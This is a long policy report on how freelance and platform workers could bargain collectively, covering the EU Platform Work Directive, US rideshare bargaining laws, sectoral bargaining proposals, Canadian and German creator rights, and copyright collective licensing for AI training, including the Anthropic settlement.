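The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to help platform workers without first requiring them to form a union. It covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and applies where a platform organizes the work and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It could therefore cover a marketplace that uses algorithms to assign work to freelance translators, rank them or suspend them, but not a website that only displays adverts.

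The directive's best-known rule is a presumption of employment. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls somebody's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This does nothing for people who really are self-employed, but several of the directive's rules on algorithms protect them too:

- The platform must tell them which automated systems it uses to monitor them or make important decisions, and what those systems take into account.
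- It may not process data on their emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will organize.
- A human being must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The person affected can demand an explanation and a review.
- The platform must give people who work through it a private and secure way to contact each other.

The last of these could matter most for organizing. A channel on the platform whose messages the platform doesn't read could reach many more people than the Facebook groups that Wood and colleagues studied.

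The directive gives employees the strongest form of voice. Platforms must inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision systems. Self-employed people must be told about such systems and can challenge individual decisions, but platforms don't have to consult their representatives. So a freelance translator could find out why an algorithm had lowered their ranking, while a union representing employed couriers could discuss the ranking system before the platform adopted it.

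Neither right covers most of the work in this field. The literary translator's three publishers and the copywriter's six businesses are clients, not platforms. The directive also regulates how platforms manage people and doesn't restrict clients from using AI instead of hiring them, so a platform could comply fully while its customers stopped posting translation jobs.

Delay has weakened the directive further. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and only four met the deadline. In the other 23, freelancers generally can't enforce its rules directly against a private company until their parliaments act, unless national law already gives them similar rights.

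The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted Convention 193 on platform work, including online freelancing, in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few, so a translator won't be able to enforce this one against a client next year. The vote is still useful to campaigners because it makes it harder for a government to argue that online freelancers fall outside labor policy.

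### A floor below the minimum wage

Many people who want better conditions for drivers oppose the American laws. Nicole Moore, president of Rideshare Drivers United, a California group that competed with SEIU's union to represent drivers, criticized them in Phenomenal World for "trading labor rights for collective bargaining". The group estimates that Californian drivers take home about $6.20 an hour after expenses and unpaid waiting. Even a first contract that raised pay by 30% would bring that figure to only $8.06, less than half of the state's minimum wage of $16.90. Reaching the minimum would take a raise of more than 170%.

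The $6.20 figure comes from a campaigning organization, and other figures are very different. Gridwise, which provides data services to gig workers, puts median gross pay at $21.92 an hour, but that covers only time spent driving and doesn't subtract fuel, repairs or depreciation. Proposition 22's guaranteed minimum also excludes time spent waiting for a ride. Moore's argument doesn't depend on the exact estimate, because even if drivers took home twice as much, $12.40, a 30% rise would still leave them slightly below the minimum wage.

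Under the Massachusetts and Illinois laws, an arbitrator must consider whether drivers earn enough to live without public benefits, and may set pay well above the minimum wage. But the arbitrator must also consider what the companies can afford, and nobody has yet used the arbitration procedure. Massachusetts also preserves any minimum standard that would otherwise apply to drivers.

Illinois is less generous. A company that complies in good faith with the bargaining law is treated as complying with about thirty other state laws, including those on the minimum wage, paid leave, workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. This protection lapses after five years unless the state has approved an agreement. Cities may not regulate bargaining between drivers and companies, and they also lose the power to set drivers' pay once the state approves an agreement. Drivers could therefore give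 up claims they might have won in court, or rules they might have won from Chicago, for a contract whose terms they can't yet know.

### Why the companies agreed

Uber supported the laws in California and Illinois, and neither Uber nor Lyft opposed the Massachusetts measure. Critics see the companies' positions as a warning. Uber says in its annual report that reclassifying drivers as employees would add significant expenses, so a law that lets drivers organize but leaves them contractors may save the company money. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien said there was "no 'third way'" between employing workers and not employing them.

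Uber's support for these laws shows that it preferred them to the likely alternatives, not that drivers would be better off without them. A company facing years of lawsuits and ballot campaigns might accept a costly law to avoid a costlier one. David Madland of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agrees that drivers meet most legal definitions of an employee. But he argues that the companies are strong enough to keep defeating reclassification, so the practical question is what can improve drivers' conditions now. British Columbia is a counterexample, although Uber could not spend $200 million there on a ballot measure like Proposition 22.

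Supporters also disagree about what they have won. Madland calls the process genuine bargaining that the state merely reviews, but Ronnie Gonzalez, a leader of the Illinois campaign, said the organization would recommend standards for the state to approve, with no contract between the companies and the unions. The legal texts partly support both descriptions. Companies must negotiate, and can end up in arbitration if they refuse to agree, but the result has no force until an official approves it. A governor hostile to unions could appoint an official who kept rejecting agreements.

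### No way to opt out

Drivers who dislike the union can refuse to join it and pay no dues, but it will still bargain for them and they will be covered by its agreement. A union normally has to win a majority of the votes in a workplace election. In Massachusetts, it can qualify with signatures from a quarter of the more active half of drivers. Jacobin complains that some unions can now represent huge numbers of drivers with little input from them. Objectors in Massachusetts had seven days to show that 25% of active drivers wanted no union, and without an organization or a contact list they had no realistic chance of doing so.

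Rewind 93.5's *Rideshare drivers could unionize in Illinois under bill passed by General Assembly* reports that Ram Villivalam, the Illinois law's sponsor, defended the low thresholds on the ground that the industry is so new. A better argument is that drivers compete with one another for rides. If they could opt out of an agreement individually, a company could offer more rides to those who accepted less pay, and the agreement would unravel as the Bangladeshi designers' five-dollar minimum for logos did. Drivers in all three states also get some control later. In Massachusetts, those with enough trips vote on any agreement, and after the first year, drivers can try to remove the union if it has no approved agreement in force.

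Low thresholds may nevertheless produce a weak union. A union that had to persuade a majority would start bargaining with thousands of drivers among those it represents who had at least thought about a dispute. If a union that needed only 8,750 signatures calls a strike, it may find that most of the other 61,250 drivers keep working. The Massachusetts law doesn't forbid strikes, but arbitration may be the only threat the union can rely on.

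### The home care precedent

The most hopeful precedent is the organizing of American home care workers, who look after elderly and disabled people at home. They too worked alone, and many were legally independent contractors. In the 1990s and early 2000s, SEIU persuaded several states to create public authorities that would bargain with these workers. According to Phenomenal World, David Rolf, who led some of these campaigns, credits the strategy with about 750,000 of the roughly 1.2 million members that SEIU gained over fourteen years.

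Most home care workers on the West Coast had earned about the minimum wage, without benefits. Their unions have now won, or are demanding, $25 an hour with health insurance, paid time off and retirement benefits. Many of these workers gained bargaining rights without first becoming employees in the full sense, and contractor status did not make their unions irrelevant, which is what critics of the drivers' laws fear will happen to drivers' unions. Reaching this point took decades of further campaigning, which suggests that a disappointing first contract in Massachusetts wouldn't prove the critics right.

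When a home care workers' union lost at the bargaining table, it could still lobby legislators for a bigger budget, because Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, supplied much of the money for wages. No legislature sets Uber's budget, and if drivers' pay goes up, Uber can raise fares and carry fewer passengers. Home care workers were also negotiating over a job that no machine could do, while drivers have to bargain as Waymo expands its driverless taxi service. Each pay increase drivers win makes driverless cars slightly cheaper by comparison.

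## How sectoral bargaining could cover freelance creators

Sectoral bargaining sets terms for a whole industry or occupation instead of one company. In Massachusetts, a law requires Uber and Lyft to bargain with their drivers, and any agreement will cover every ride-hailing driver in the state. This approach would suit a copywriter with six clients, who would need one agreement instead of six, and no client could undercut the others by refusing to sign.

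### Three designs

In the most common European design, unions negotiate with employers' associations, and the state extends the agreement to firms that took no part. Extension requires a union with some standing in the trade, employers who are willing or obliged to negotiate as a group, and an official with the power to extend the agreement. American unions can ask employers to bargain as a group but can't insist on it, according to the *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions.

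A standards board is a council of workers, employers and usually officials that recommends or sets minimum terms for a sector. It can work without a strong union or willing employers, but only if the government appoints the members and acts on what they decide. A 2021 Detroit ordinance lets 150 workers in an industry petition for a board. The first board, for sports arena workers, delivered its advice in November 2025. A board that can only recommend terms gives workers a hearing but no power to set them. Colorado's board for direct care workers recommended $25 an hour by 2026, and the legislature settled on $17.

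With certification, a public body recognizes one association as the bargaining representative of all self-employed people in an occupation. This requires a legal definition of the occupation, a way to measure the association's support, protection from competition law and a list of buyers who must negotiate. Massachusetts combined certification with extension by certifying one drivers' union and then applying its agreement to every company.

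### American proposals

*Clean Slate for Worker Power* (2020), from Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, proposes replacing American labor law. Under its plan, a worker organization could demand a bargaining panel for a sector once it had 5,000 members there or 10% of the workforce, whichever was lower. For interpreters and translators, who hold 73,900 jobs in the US, the threshold would be 5,000 people, or about 7%. Several organizations could share the workers' seats on the panel in proportion to their membership. An agreement would bind every firm in the sector once the labor secretary approved it.

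Common Dreams (2020) quoted the claim that under such agreements it would "no longer matter very much who is an employee", but the plan is narrower. It protects bargaining by contractors who have no employees, invest little beyond their own tools and "share the same economic relationship with a single company". If that last phrase describes a group, translators who work for one publisher could bargain with that publisher. If it means that each person may have only one client, translators and copywriters with several clients would be left out.

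How sectors are defined also matters. *Clean Slate* suggests using the government's industry codes, which sort businesses by what they sell. The copywriter's clients, a dentist, a hotel and a charity, would then belong to three different sectors, none of which has many copywriters. Freelancers need sectors defined by occupation. They would also have to wait for a say over AI, because bargaining in sectors with few union members would cover pay, benefits, scheduling, leave, safety and equity, but not technology.

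The same center addressed most of these problems six years later. Its proposed state law, explained in the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide & FAQs* (2026), covers everyone whose work is "not completely free from employer control", whatever their contract calls them. A copywriter who follows a client's brief and revises on request would probably qualify. A union could ask for a sector defined by occupation. Both sides would have to bargain over technology use and job displacement, and a state could limit the system to bargaining over AI.

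The center offers two versions of the law. In the one with a stronger state board, the board can name an employers' representative if none comes forward, and it supervises joint action that displaces competition. Freelancers would need that version because their protection from antitrust law would depend on active state supervision, and because their clients have no association that could be required to bargain.

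The Center for American Progress's *Fast Facts About Massachusetts Rideshare Sectoral Bargaining* suggests extending the Massachusetts law's model to other industries, especially where new technology threatens job quality. The model is designed to cover contractors, and workers can raise AI as a condition of work, as drivers have in their dispute over facial recognition. As a way to reduce free riding, the think tank's *State Rideshare Collective Bargaining Policies Hold Great Promise* cites countries where unions help deliver public benefits to their members, which gives people a reason to join. A state could similarly let a certified translators' association run publicly funded retraining.

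The Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups published the newest plan, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, on 30 November 2026. The plan credits unions with winning limits on surveillance and protection against displacement, and it urges lawmakers to pass the PRO Act, which would apply the three-part test from California's Assembly Bill 5 to union rights. Translators of novels might then gain the right to unionize, because their publisher would struggle to show that translation lies outside its usual business. A copywriter who writes web pages for a dental practice would remain a contractor with no right to bargain, because the dentist could easily show that the work lies outside the practice's usual business.

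| Proposal | Would it reach freelancers? | Is AI a subject of bargaining? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Slate | Some, depending on how the single-company condition is read | Not at first, in sectors with few union members |
| Model state law | Most | Yes, both sides must bargain over it |
| Center for American Progress | Yes, in occupations a state chooses | Yes, where it affects working conditions |
| Economic Policy Institute | Through the PRO Act, those who pass as employees under its test | Yes, as a main purpose |

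Other proposals aim to remove a federal barrier that doesn't apply to freelancers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (2026) proposes that Congress let states require multiemployer bargaining over AI, which federal labor law now prevents. Rhinehart (2026), in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, warns that loosening federal control would also free hostile states to weaken unions. That is a serious worry for staff writers, but federal labor law already excludes independent contractors, so a state could pass a bargaining law for freelance translators now.

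### Two laws that stalled

New Zealand went further than any American state. Under its Fair Pay Agreements law, in force from 1 December 2022, a union could start bargaining for an industry or occupation with the support of 1,000 workers or 10% of the workforce, or by meeting a public interest test for vulnerable workers, according to kliemt.blog. The terms would have covered all employees in the industry or occupation, including those whose employers took no part. A state authority could set the terms, according to *Fair Pay Agreements*, a page from the country's security industry.

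The law lasted just over a year. The parties that won the 2023 election had campaigned against it, and the repeal took effect on 20 December, according to MBIE's *Fair Pay Agreements legislation*, a government record. RNZ's *Parliament repeals Fair Pay Agreements* (2023) reported that no agreement had taken effect. The Massachusetts drivers' union took about as long just to qualify for its contact list. New Zealand's experience is little evidence of whether sectoral agreements raise pay or restrain technology, but it shows that one election can end a system before any agreement takes effect.

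California's Fast Food Council still formally exists but has never used its power to raise the industry's minimum wage. The state created the council in 2023 as part of a compromise. According to Phenomenal World, unions dropped their demand that chains such as McDonald's share liability for labor violations at their franchisees' restaurants, and in return the industry accepted the council and a $20 minimum wage. The wage took effect in April 2024, and the council may raise it each year by inflation or 3.5%, whichever is lower.

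The council has not held a full meeting since its chair left in mid-2025. The law requires one at least every six months, but the state's labor department told Restaurant Business that the council can't meet without a chair. Workers were still pressing Governor Newsom to appoint a chair in May 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), and the official member list showed the seat vacant in June. A single 3.5% raise would be worth 70 cents an hour, or $1,400 a year to someone working 2,000 hours.

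The legislature set the $20 fast food wage, so workers received it whether or not the council met. This is a reason to write a basic AI rule for freelancers, such as a duty to disclose machine drafts, into the law itself and leave only the details to a board. The liability that fast food unions gave up also matters for freelancers, because a board that regulated only agencies would not reach a company like Harlequin France, which chose to use machine translation and moved the work to an agency.

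### Certified but short of counterparts in Canada

Canada's federal Status of the Artist Act, passed in 1992, is the closest existing match to what freelance creators want. It covers independent contractors, including authors, performers and directors. A labor board defines a sector and certifies the association most representative of its artists. The association can then require a producer to negotiate a "scale agreement", which sets minimum terms and leaves each artist free to ask for more. After set periods without a deal, the artists may collectively withhold their work. Certified bodies include associations of writers and of literary translators.

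In 2014, the Supreme Court of Canada read the Act broadly, holding that two visual artists' associations could bargain over minimum fees for showing existing works. The National Gallery had refused to bargain over these fees, arguing that they were a matter for copyright owners. A scale agreement may also deal with matters related to the artists' services, so it seems that one could include terms on AI, perhaps including a fee for training on existing works.

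The Act's weakness is that it obliges only federal institutions and federally regulated broadcasters to negotiate. It doesn't cover private book publishers, the main clients of literary translators, so the translators' association is certified to bargain but can't use the Act to make those publishers negotiate. Canadian screenwriters won AI terms in 2024 after voting to authorize a strike, but their agreement was with independent producers, whom the federal Act doesn't oblige to bargain. The terms are therefore better evidence for the strength of an organized guild than for the Act.

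Quebec amended its own law in 2022 so that recognized associations of writers can negotiate collectively with publishers. This addresses the gap directly, but only in one province and mainly for French-language publishing, where the buyers are few and close together.

### Germany's right to fair pay

Since 2002, German law has given every author, including translators, a right to equitable remuneration for the use of a work. An author can ask a court to correct a contract that pays less. Authors' associations can agree "joint remuneration rules" with individual publishers or publishers' associations. A fee that follows such a rule counts as equitable, so a publisher that signs is protected from lawsuits over it. If talks fail, either side can take the matter to an arbitration board, but the other can reject the board's proposal.

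The threat of litigation has mattered to translators. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice decided that a translator paid an ordinary page fee should normally also receive 0.8% of the net price of each hardcover sold beyond the first 5,000 copies, and 0.4% for paperbacks. A hardcover with a net price of €20 that sold 25,000 copies would bring the translator an extra €3,200. The ruling gave both sides a figure to negotiate from, and in 2014 the translators' association VdÜ agreed a joint rule with a small group of publishers.

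Critics on the left doubt that legal mechanisms can do this much. The Nation's *Silicon Valley’s Offer of Sectoral Bargaining Is a Trick* argues that workers in countries with sectoral bargaining won their standards by organizing and striking, and that employers are now eroding those standards. German translators are a partial exception, because their leverage came from a right that each of them could enforce alone. But most publishers did not sign the 2014 rule, which suggests that publishers fear lawsuits less than film studios fear strikes. Translators who sue also risk losing future commissions.

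The system is poorly suited to governing AI. Joint rules define fair pay, so they could set a price for an author's work but could hardly stop a publisher from using a machine. The 2014 rule was written for people who translate from scratch. Someone who only corrects a machine's draft may not contribute enough original expression to count as an author, and would then have no claim to equitable remuneration. As publishers replace translation with post-editing, fewer people might be able to use the law.

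### Two thousand translators in one state

If an American state passed the Massachusetts law with "translator" in place of "driver", and 2,000 freelance translators there met the minimum amount of work, the 1,000 above the median would count as active. An association would need 50 signatures to get the contact list and 250 to represent everybody. Many associations could collect 50 at one annual meeting, so the thresholds that were hard for drivers to meet would be easy for translators.

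The trouble starts with the word "active". The Massachusetts board counts rides, which are much alike. Translation jobs aren't, as three invented translators show over six months:

| | Jobs | Words | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary translator | 1 | 90,000 | $11,700 |
| Commercial translator | 60 | 200,000 | $20,000 |
| Post-editor | 150 | 500,000 | $20,000 |

A minimum of five jobs would exclude the literary translator. Counting words would favour people who correct machine drafts, because they get through more text. Fees are the fairest of the three measures, but under any of them, a translator who lost most of their clients to AI last year would drop below the median and lose their say. A state could prevent this by looking back three years instead of six months, though this would also include some people who have left the trade for good.

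No single company has contact details for all the freelancers in a field. Uber has them for all its drivers, but a translator's clients have them only for the translators they hire. American businesses report payments to contractors to the tax authorities if they exceed a threshold, which is generally $2,000 a year from 2026. The form gives the contractor's name and address but not the kind of work, and tax records are confidential. Translation agencies would be a better source, since each may have hundreds of translators on its books.

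More parties would have to bargain on the clients' side than on the translators' side. Uber and Lyft can meet the Massachusetts 80% approval rule by themselves. Suppose the state's translators have 400 clients. The ten largest buy 30% of the work, and the other 390 buy equal shares of the rest. Even if all ten agreed, the translators would need another 279 clients to reach 80%.

Clients could also send work out of the state. If the agreement set a minimum of 12 cents a word and a translator elsewhere charged 8, a publisher would save $3,600 on a 90,000-word novel.

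### What a law could fix

Registration would produce the list of translators. The state could require any business that spends more than, say, $50,000 a year on translation to tell the labor board whom it paid. The board could combine the returns and pass on names and contact details without revealing who works for whom, because some freelancers regard their client list as a trade secret. People who work only for small clients could add themselves.

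If the law required the ten largest buyers to bargain together, with arbitration after a deadlock, the translators would negotiate with one body instead of 400 buyers. However, 70% of the work in the example would stay outside the agreement. This approach would work better in book publishing, where a few large houses buy much of the work, and much worse for the copywriter, whose clients may all fall below any sensible threshold.

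A more promising idea is to attach rules to the product that a company sells. A state could require publishers to disclose when a translated novel sold there began as a machine draft, whether the person who corrected it lives in Ohio or Spain. The US Supreme Court set a precedent in 2023 when it let California keep its ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs confined in cramped pens, even if the pork comes from another state. Publishers might still challenge a disclosure rule as compelled speech. German law applies a similar principle to pay. Authors can claim equitable remuneration when a contract concerns substantial use of their work in Germany, even if the contract chooses foreign law.

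Product rules would also close the gap that probably lets a fully driverless service escape the drivers' laws. A law for translators could require bargaining by companies that sell translated books, rather than those that hire translators. A publisher then couldn't avoid bargaining by ending its last translator's contract.

Sectoral bargaining would leave some gaps. A law could make a publisher negotiate over machine translation, but it could not realistically make the publisher commission a novel. If releasing an uncorrected machine translation would lose the publisher few readers, an arbitrator who awards a high fee may simply reduce the number of commissions. Enforcement would also be difficult because inspectors cannot reliably detect AI in a finished text. They would need to see drafts, invoices and software records, which is practical at ten large publishers but not at 400 clients.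 The companies that build the models would not take part in the bargaining unless they also sell translations.

These limits make notice the most realistic goal for an occupation whose work is spread across many small buyers. A fee floor would best suit work that is concentrated in large firms and hard to move, such as subtitling for a national broadcaster.

### Can 250 people bind 2,000?

One objection is that the 250 signers in the example are only an eighth of the translators. New Zealand's workplace minister, Brooke van Velden, similarly complained in Scoop's *Milestone Reached On Repeal Of Fair Pay Agreements Legislation* that a union and a small number of workers could start the process. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that compulsory union representation would probably go against independent workers' interests.

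The objection is weaker where signers choose only who negotiates. In Massachusetts, the terms take effect only if most of those voting approve them and the state then agrees. A sectoral agreement normally sets a minimum, so established translators can still charge more. Without an agreement, a client's standard contract often binds freelancers, who have no vote on its terms.

A minimum rate binds freelancers who want to charge less. Beginners with no reputation may get work only by undercutting others, and post-editors, who correct machine translations, would lose their income if literary translators won a ban on machine drafts. Both groups could be outvoted in a fair ballot.

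One answer is to require more support for an agreement. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy would require ratification by "a majority vote of all workers in the sector". If that means a majority of everyone covered, not just of those who vote, 1,001 of the 2,000 translators would have to vote yes. Hollywood's writers are far better organized, but their 2026 contract would have failed that test because the 90% of voters who approved it were under 39% of the guild's members. Such a rule would protect the minority, but it would make agreements almost impossible.

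Proportional seats, as in *Clean Slate*, would do more. If 400 of the 2,000 translators joined a literary association and 200 joined one for post-editors, both groups would reach the plan's 10% threshold, and the post-editors would hold a third of the workers' seats. The post-editors could still lose a vote, but they would know about a proposed ban in time to oppose it, and the plan obliges representatives to act for the whole sector. A similar conflict arose in Quebec in 2023, when members of the writers' union revolted against its plan to take dues from royalties.

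The level of support required could also depend on what an agreement does. A duty to disclose machine drafts takes no work away from post-editors, the translators who are happy to correct those drafts, so a majority of those voting seems enough. A minimum fee prices some people out, and a ban removes a kind of work. A ban could reasonably require a separate majority among the people who do that work, though post-editors could then veto the rule that literary translators may want most.

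## Copyright licences as a way to bargain with AI developers

A sectoral bargaining law could get publishers to negotiate, but probably not the companies that build the models publishers use. Those companies train their models on enormous numbers of texts and pictures, some of which belong to freelancers who kept their copyrights. These freelancers can withhold permission even when nobody is offering them work. An illustrator without commissions can't usefully go on strike, but may still own the copyright in twenty years of drawings and could refuse to license them.

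A developer wouldn't notice one illustrator's refusal to license their work, and wouldn't pay lawyers to negotiate with illustrators one at a time. Songwriters had a similar problem with restaurants and radio stations, and responded by forming collecting societies.

### How a collecting society works

A collecting society licenses the copyrights of many creators together and shares out the money. For example, a songwriter authorizes the society to license their songs, and a radio station pays the society one fee for the whole catalogue. The society uses the station's records to estimate how often the station played each song, deducts its costs and pays the songwriter a share.

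An ordinary collective licence covers only creators who have authorized the collecting society that grants it. An extended collective licence, which needs a special law, also covers non-members who hold rights in the same kind of work, unless they opt out. A school with such a licence can photocopy a book without checking whether its author is a member. The Nordic countries developed this model, and few creators there opt out, according to Queen Mary University of London's *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024), a set of seminar slides.

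An ordinary licence treats a creator who does nothing as having refused, while an extended licence treats them as having agreed. A statutory licence goes further by letting anyone use the work for a fee, whatever the creator wants, so creators receive compensation but have no voice.

### Why pooling rights can be legal

In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the television network CBS accused two songwriters' societies of price-fixing because each charged one price for the works of competing songwriters. The US Supreme Court refused to treat their licence as automatically illegal. It reasoned that immediate access to millions of songs was a different product from any single song, and that no songwriter could sell it alone. Courts therefore had to weigh the licence's benefits against its harm to competition, and CBS eventually lost.

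The 1,000 translators who refuse to correct machine drafts for 40 offer the client nothing new, because it could already hire any of them separately. If they combined their old translations in one database, with clean files and clear ownership, they would be selling something none of them could sell alone. That would give them a much better antitrust defence, though no American court seems to have tested that defence in a case about AI training.

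The safeguards that helped the songwriters also limit what a pool can demand. Songwriters could still license their songs individually, so a network could bypass the society and deal directly with the most popular songwriters. Court orders also require the two societies to license anyone who applies, and a judge sets the fee if the sides can't agree. European societies must negotiate in good faith and offer objective, non-discriminatory terms. A society regulated in this way can raise the price of its members' work but can't easily refuse a buyer, so its members give up some of their power to withhold consent.

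### The proposal for bargaining over data

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers, creative professionals and others to bargain with AI developers through trusted representatives. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. AI also makes it easier to extract the useful parts of information. They expect this to benefit whoever has the most capital and leave everyone else with little reason to produce anything new.

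Under the proposal, each representative would hold a large group's information and release it to developers on negotiated terms. These could include payment, reports on how the developer uses the material, or limits on what it does with the resulting system. Members would also have to stop developers from getting the same material elsewhere without negotiating.

Suppose a translators' pool offers a developer 20,000 corrected translations. The developer wants to know whether they will improve its model, but if the pool hands them over for testing, the developer has less reason to pay for them. A neutral party could hold the files in escrow and test them, perhaps by training a small model with and without them. The pool would also need an estimate of the improvement to judge whether the developer's offer was good, and records of where each text came from so that it could pay the right translators.

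Vincent and colleagues suspect that the law may be the most basic obstacle, since producers who fear antitrust suits won't organize. They ask the FTC and the Department of Justice for guidance or a "safe harbor" rule confirming that these joint ventures are legal, and suggest that American states might also be able to protect them. They concede in a footnote that workers could form cartels that harm markets. Their position paper doesn't test whether developers would bargain.

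### Would a developer miss the work?

The proposal depends on developers needing what the group withholds. Suppose a developer could train on a million books, and each doubling of the number of books is worth $10 million to it. This assumption reflects how models gain less from each additional text as the collection grows. If the group withholds its books, the developer's loss per book is the most it would pay for permission to use each one.

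| Books withheld | Loss to the developer | Loss per book |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | $14 |
| 100,000 | $1.5 million | $15 |
| 500,000 | $10 million | $20 |
| 900,000 | $33 million | $37 |

A pool with a tenth of the books has hardly more leverage per book than a single author. Its main advantage is that one contract can cover 100,000 books, whereas negotiating over a single book would cost both sides more than $14. Only a pool that controls most of the supply can raise the price much, and even then the sums in this example are small.

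Scarce material should give freelancers more bargaining power. A pool of specialist medical translations in a small language, for example, might contain most of what exists. Recent journalism also has continuing value, because AI systems look up current sources when they answer questions. A novelist has less bargaining power over old books, since developers may already have trained on them. Removing one book's influence from a finished model is very hard without retraining the model, so refusing a licence mainly affects later models.

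A licensing society may find it easier to recruit members than a campaign on rates does, because it rewards only the people whose work it licenses. But the reward comes late. According to Wolters Kluwer's legal blog series *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), small and independent creators often lack the knowledge or time to join a voluntary scheme, which leaves its catalogue incomplete and less useful to a developer.

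Developers can also license works from somebody else. The same series cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 direct licensing deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, mostly out of reach for small creators. According to MLex, EU governments told the Council, where they meet to make laws, that collecting societies rarely license works for AI training, and most governments that replied blamed developers' unwillingness to negotiate. Developers have even less reason to negotiate if the law lets them use the works for free.

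### What developers may use for free

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and courts have not settled whether AI training qualifies. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, written for a copyright owners' lobby group, Kupferschmid (2026) counts more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies, most of which involve this question.

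In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with AI companies. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had acquired legally, but did not allow it to keep pirated ones. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal because a model can flood the market with competing works. That reasoning would probably appeal to freelancers, since it treats something close to displacement as a legal harm. The writers suing Meta lost because they had not produced evidence of that harm.

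In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the decision is of limited use to novelists and illustrators. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

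An exception in EU copyright law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the rights. According to Hollich (2026), in the Creative Commons presentation *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, the EU Court of Justice held in *Like Company v. Google* that this exception allows training but that a model's output may infringe copyright. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because ChatGPT stored and reproduced song lyrics.

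European creators therefore have to opt out of the exception before they can sell training rights. They have no standard way to do this, and many web crawlers ignore their instructions. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether Nordic collecting societies comply with EU law when they sell licences for uses that copyright exceptions already permit. Where an exception clearly applies, the buyer doesn't need permission, so the society can't bargain by withholding it.

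### The Anthropic settlement

Judge Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The company settled for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright recovery on record, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 books. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon product number (ASIN) and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, and these requirements excluded many of the books Anthropic had downloaded. The settlement does not cover work such as copywriters' web pages or designers' logos.

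The settlement money goes to copyright owners and to authors who still earn royalties, so a translator who sold all rights for a flat fee would have no claim. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, claimants came forward for 91.3% of the books, compared with a claim rate of about 10% in a typical class action. This is encouraging for anyone trying to organize authors, although claiming money that a company has already agreed to pay is a weak test of solidarity.

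The payment for each book is simple to calculate. The novelist Courtney Milan, whose figures appear in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), subtracted about $122.5 million for lawyers and other costs:

- $1,500 million − $122.5 million = $1,377.5 million
- $1,377.5 million ÷ 440,490 claimed books = about $3,127 a book

An author whose publisher still holds the rights normally gets half, about $1,564, and two co-authors would get $782 each. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, expected about $21 million. The first instalment, $2,203.56 a book, was due in the week of 23 November. Anthropic floated on the stock market that month and has to pay the rest into the fund within 30 days of the flotation.

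Fortune (2026) carried a report that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic has said that none of its commercially released models was trained on any part of the two libraries, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Either way, authors gave up only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over its later conduct and its models' output. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files.

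The settlement's $3,127 per book was essentially compensation for piracy, so it doesn't set a price for future training. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy the books and train on them without a licence. At $15 each, all 482,460 would cost about $7.2 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic agreed to pay. Other judges may disagree with Alsup, whose ruling on training applied only to the three authors who brought the case.

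A class action is also a poor way to create a standing licence. In 2011 a court rejected a settlement over Google's book-scanning project, partly because authors would have given up future claims. The Anthropic settlement avoided that objection by covering only past claims. People outside the settlement can still bring their own cases (Authors Alliance, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, 2026), and some already have.

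### Collective licences in Europe

Britain's voluntary scheme for text has developed slowly. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying of published works, planned to launch a licence for AI training in the third quarter of 2025. In March 2026 publishers were still registering their works, and the agency had only begun early discussions with AI companies (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). There is no sign yet that a major developer has bought the licence. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agency's existing licence lets companies' staff use published works with AI tools at work but doesn't cover training. The new licence covers only text, so illustrators will need another scheme.

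Sweden's music society, STIM, announced a collective AI licence in September 2025. That December, Denmark approved its first extended collective licence for AI, which lets the society Tekst & Node license literary works for use in the internal AI tools of schools, companies and other institutions (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). Authors who reserved their mining rights receive a share of the fees without doing anything more, and those who object can opt out of the licence too. The customers are organisations that use AI, so authors are not yet bargaining with the companies that train the big models.

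Spain's attempt to cover those companies failed. Its government published a draft decree on extended licences for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work whose owner had opted out, but didn't specify how they could remove it from a finished model, according to Wolters Kluwer. Extended licensing would have solved the problem of getting enough creators to join by presuming their consent, which many Spanish authors found unacceptable.

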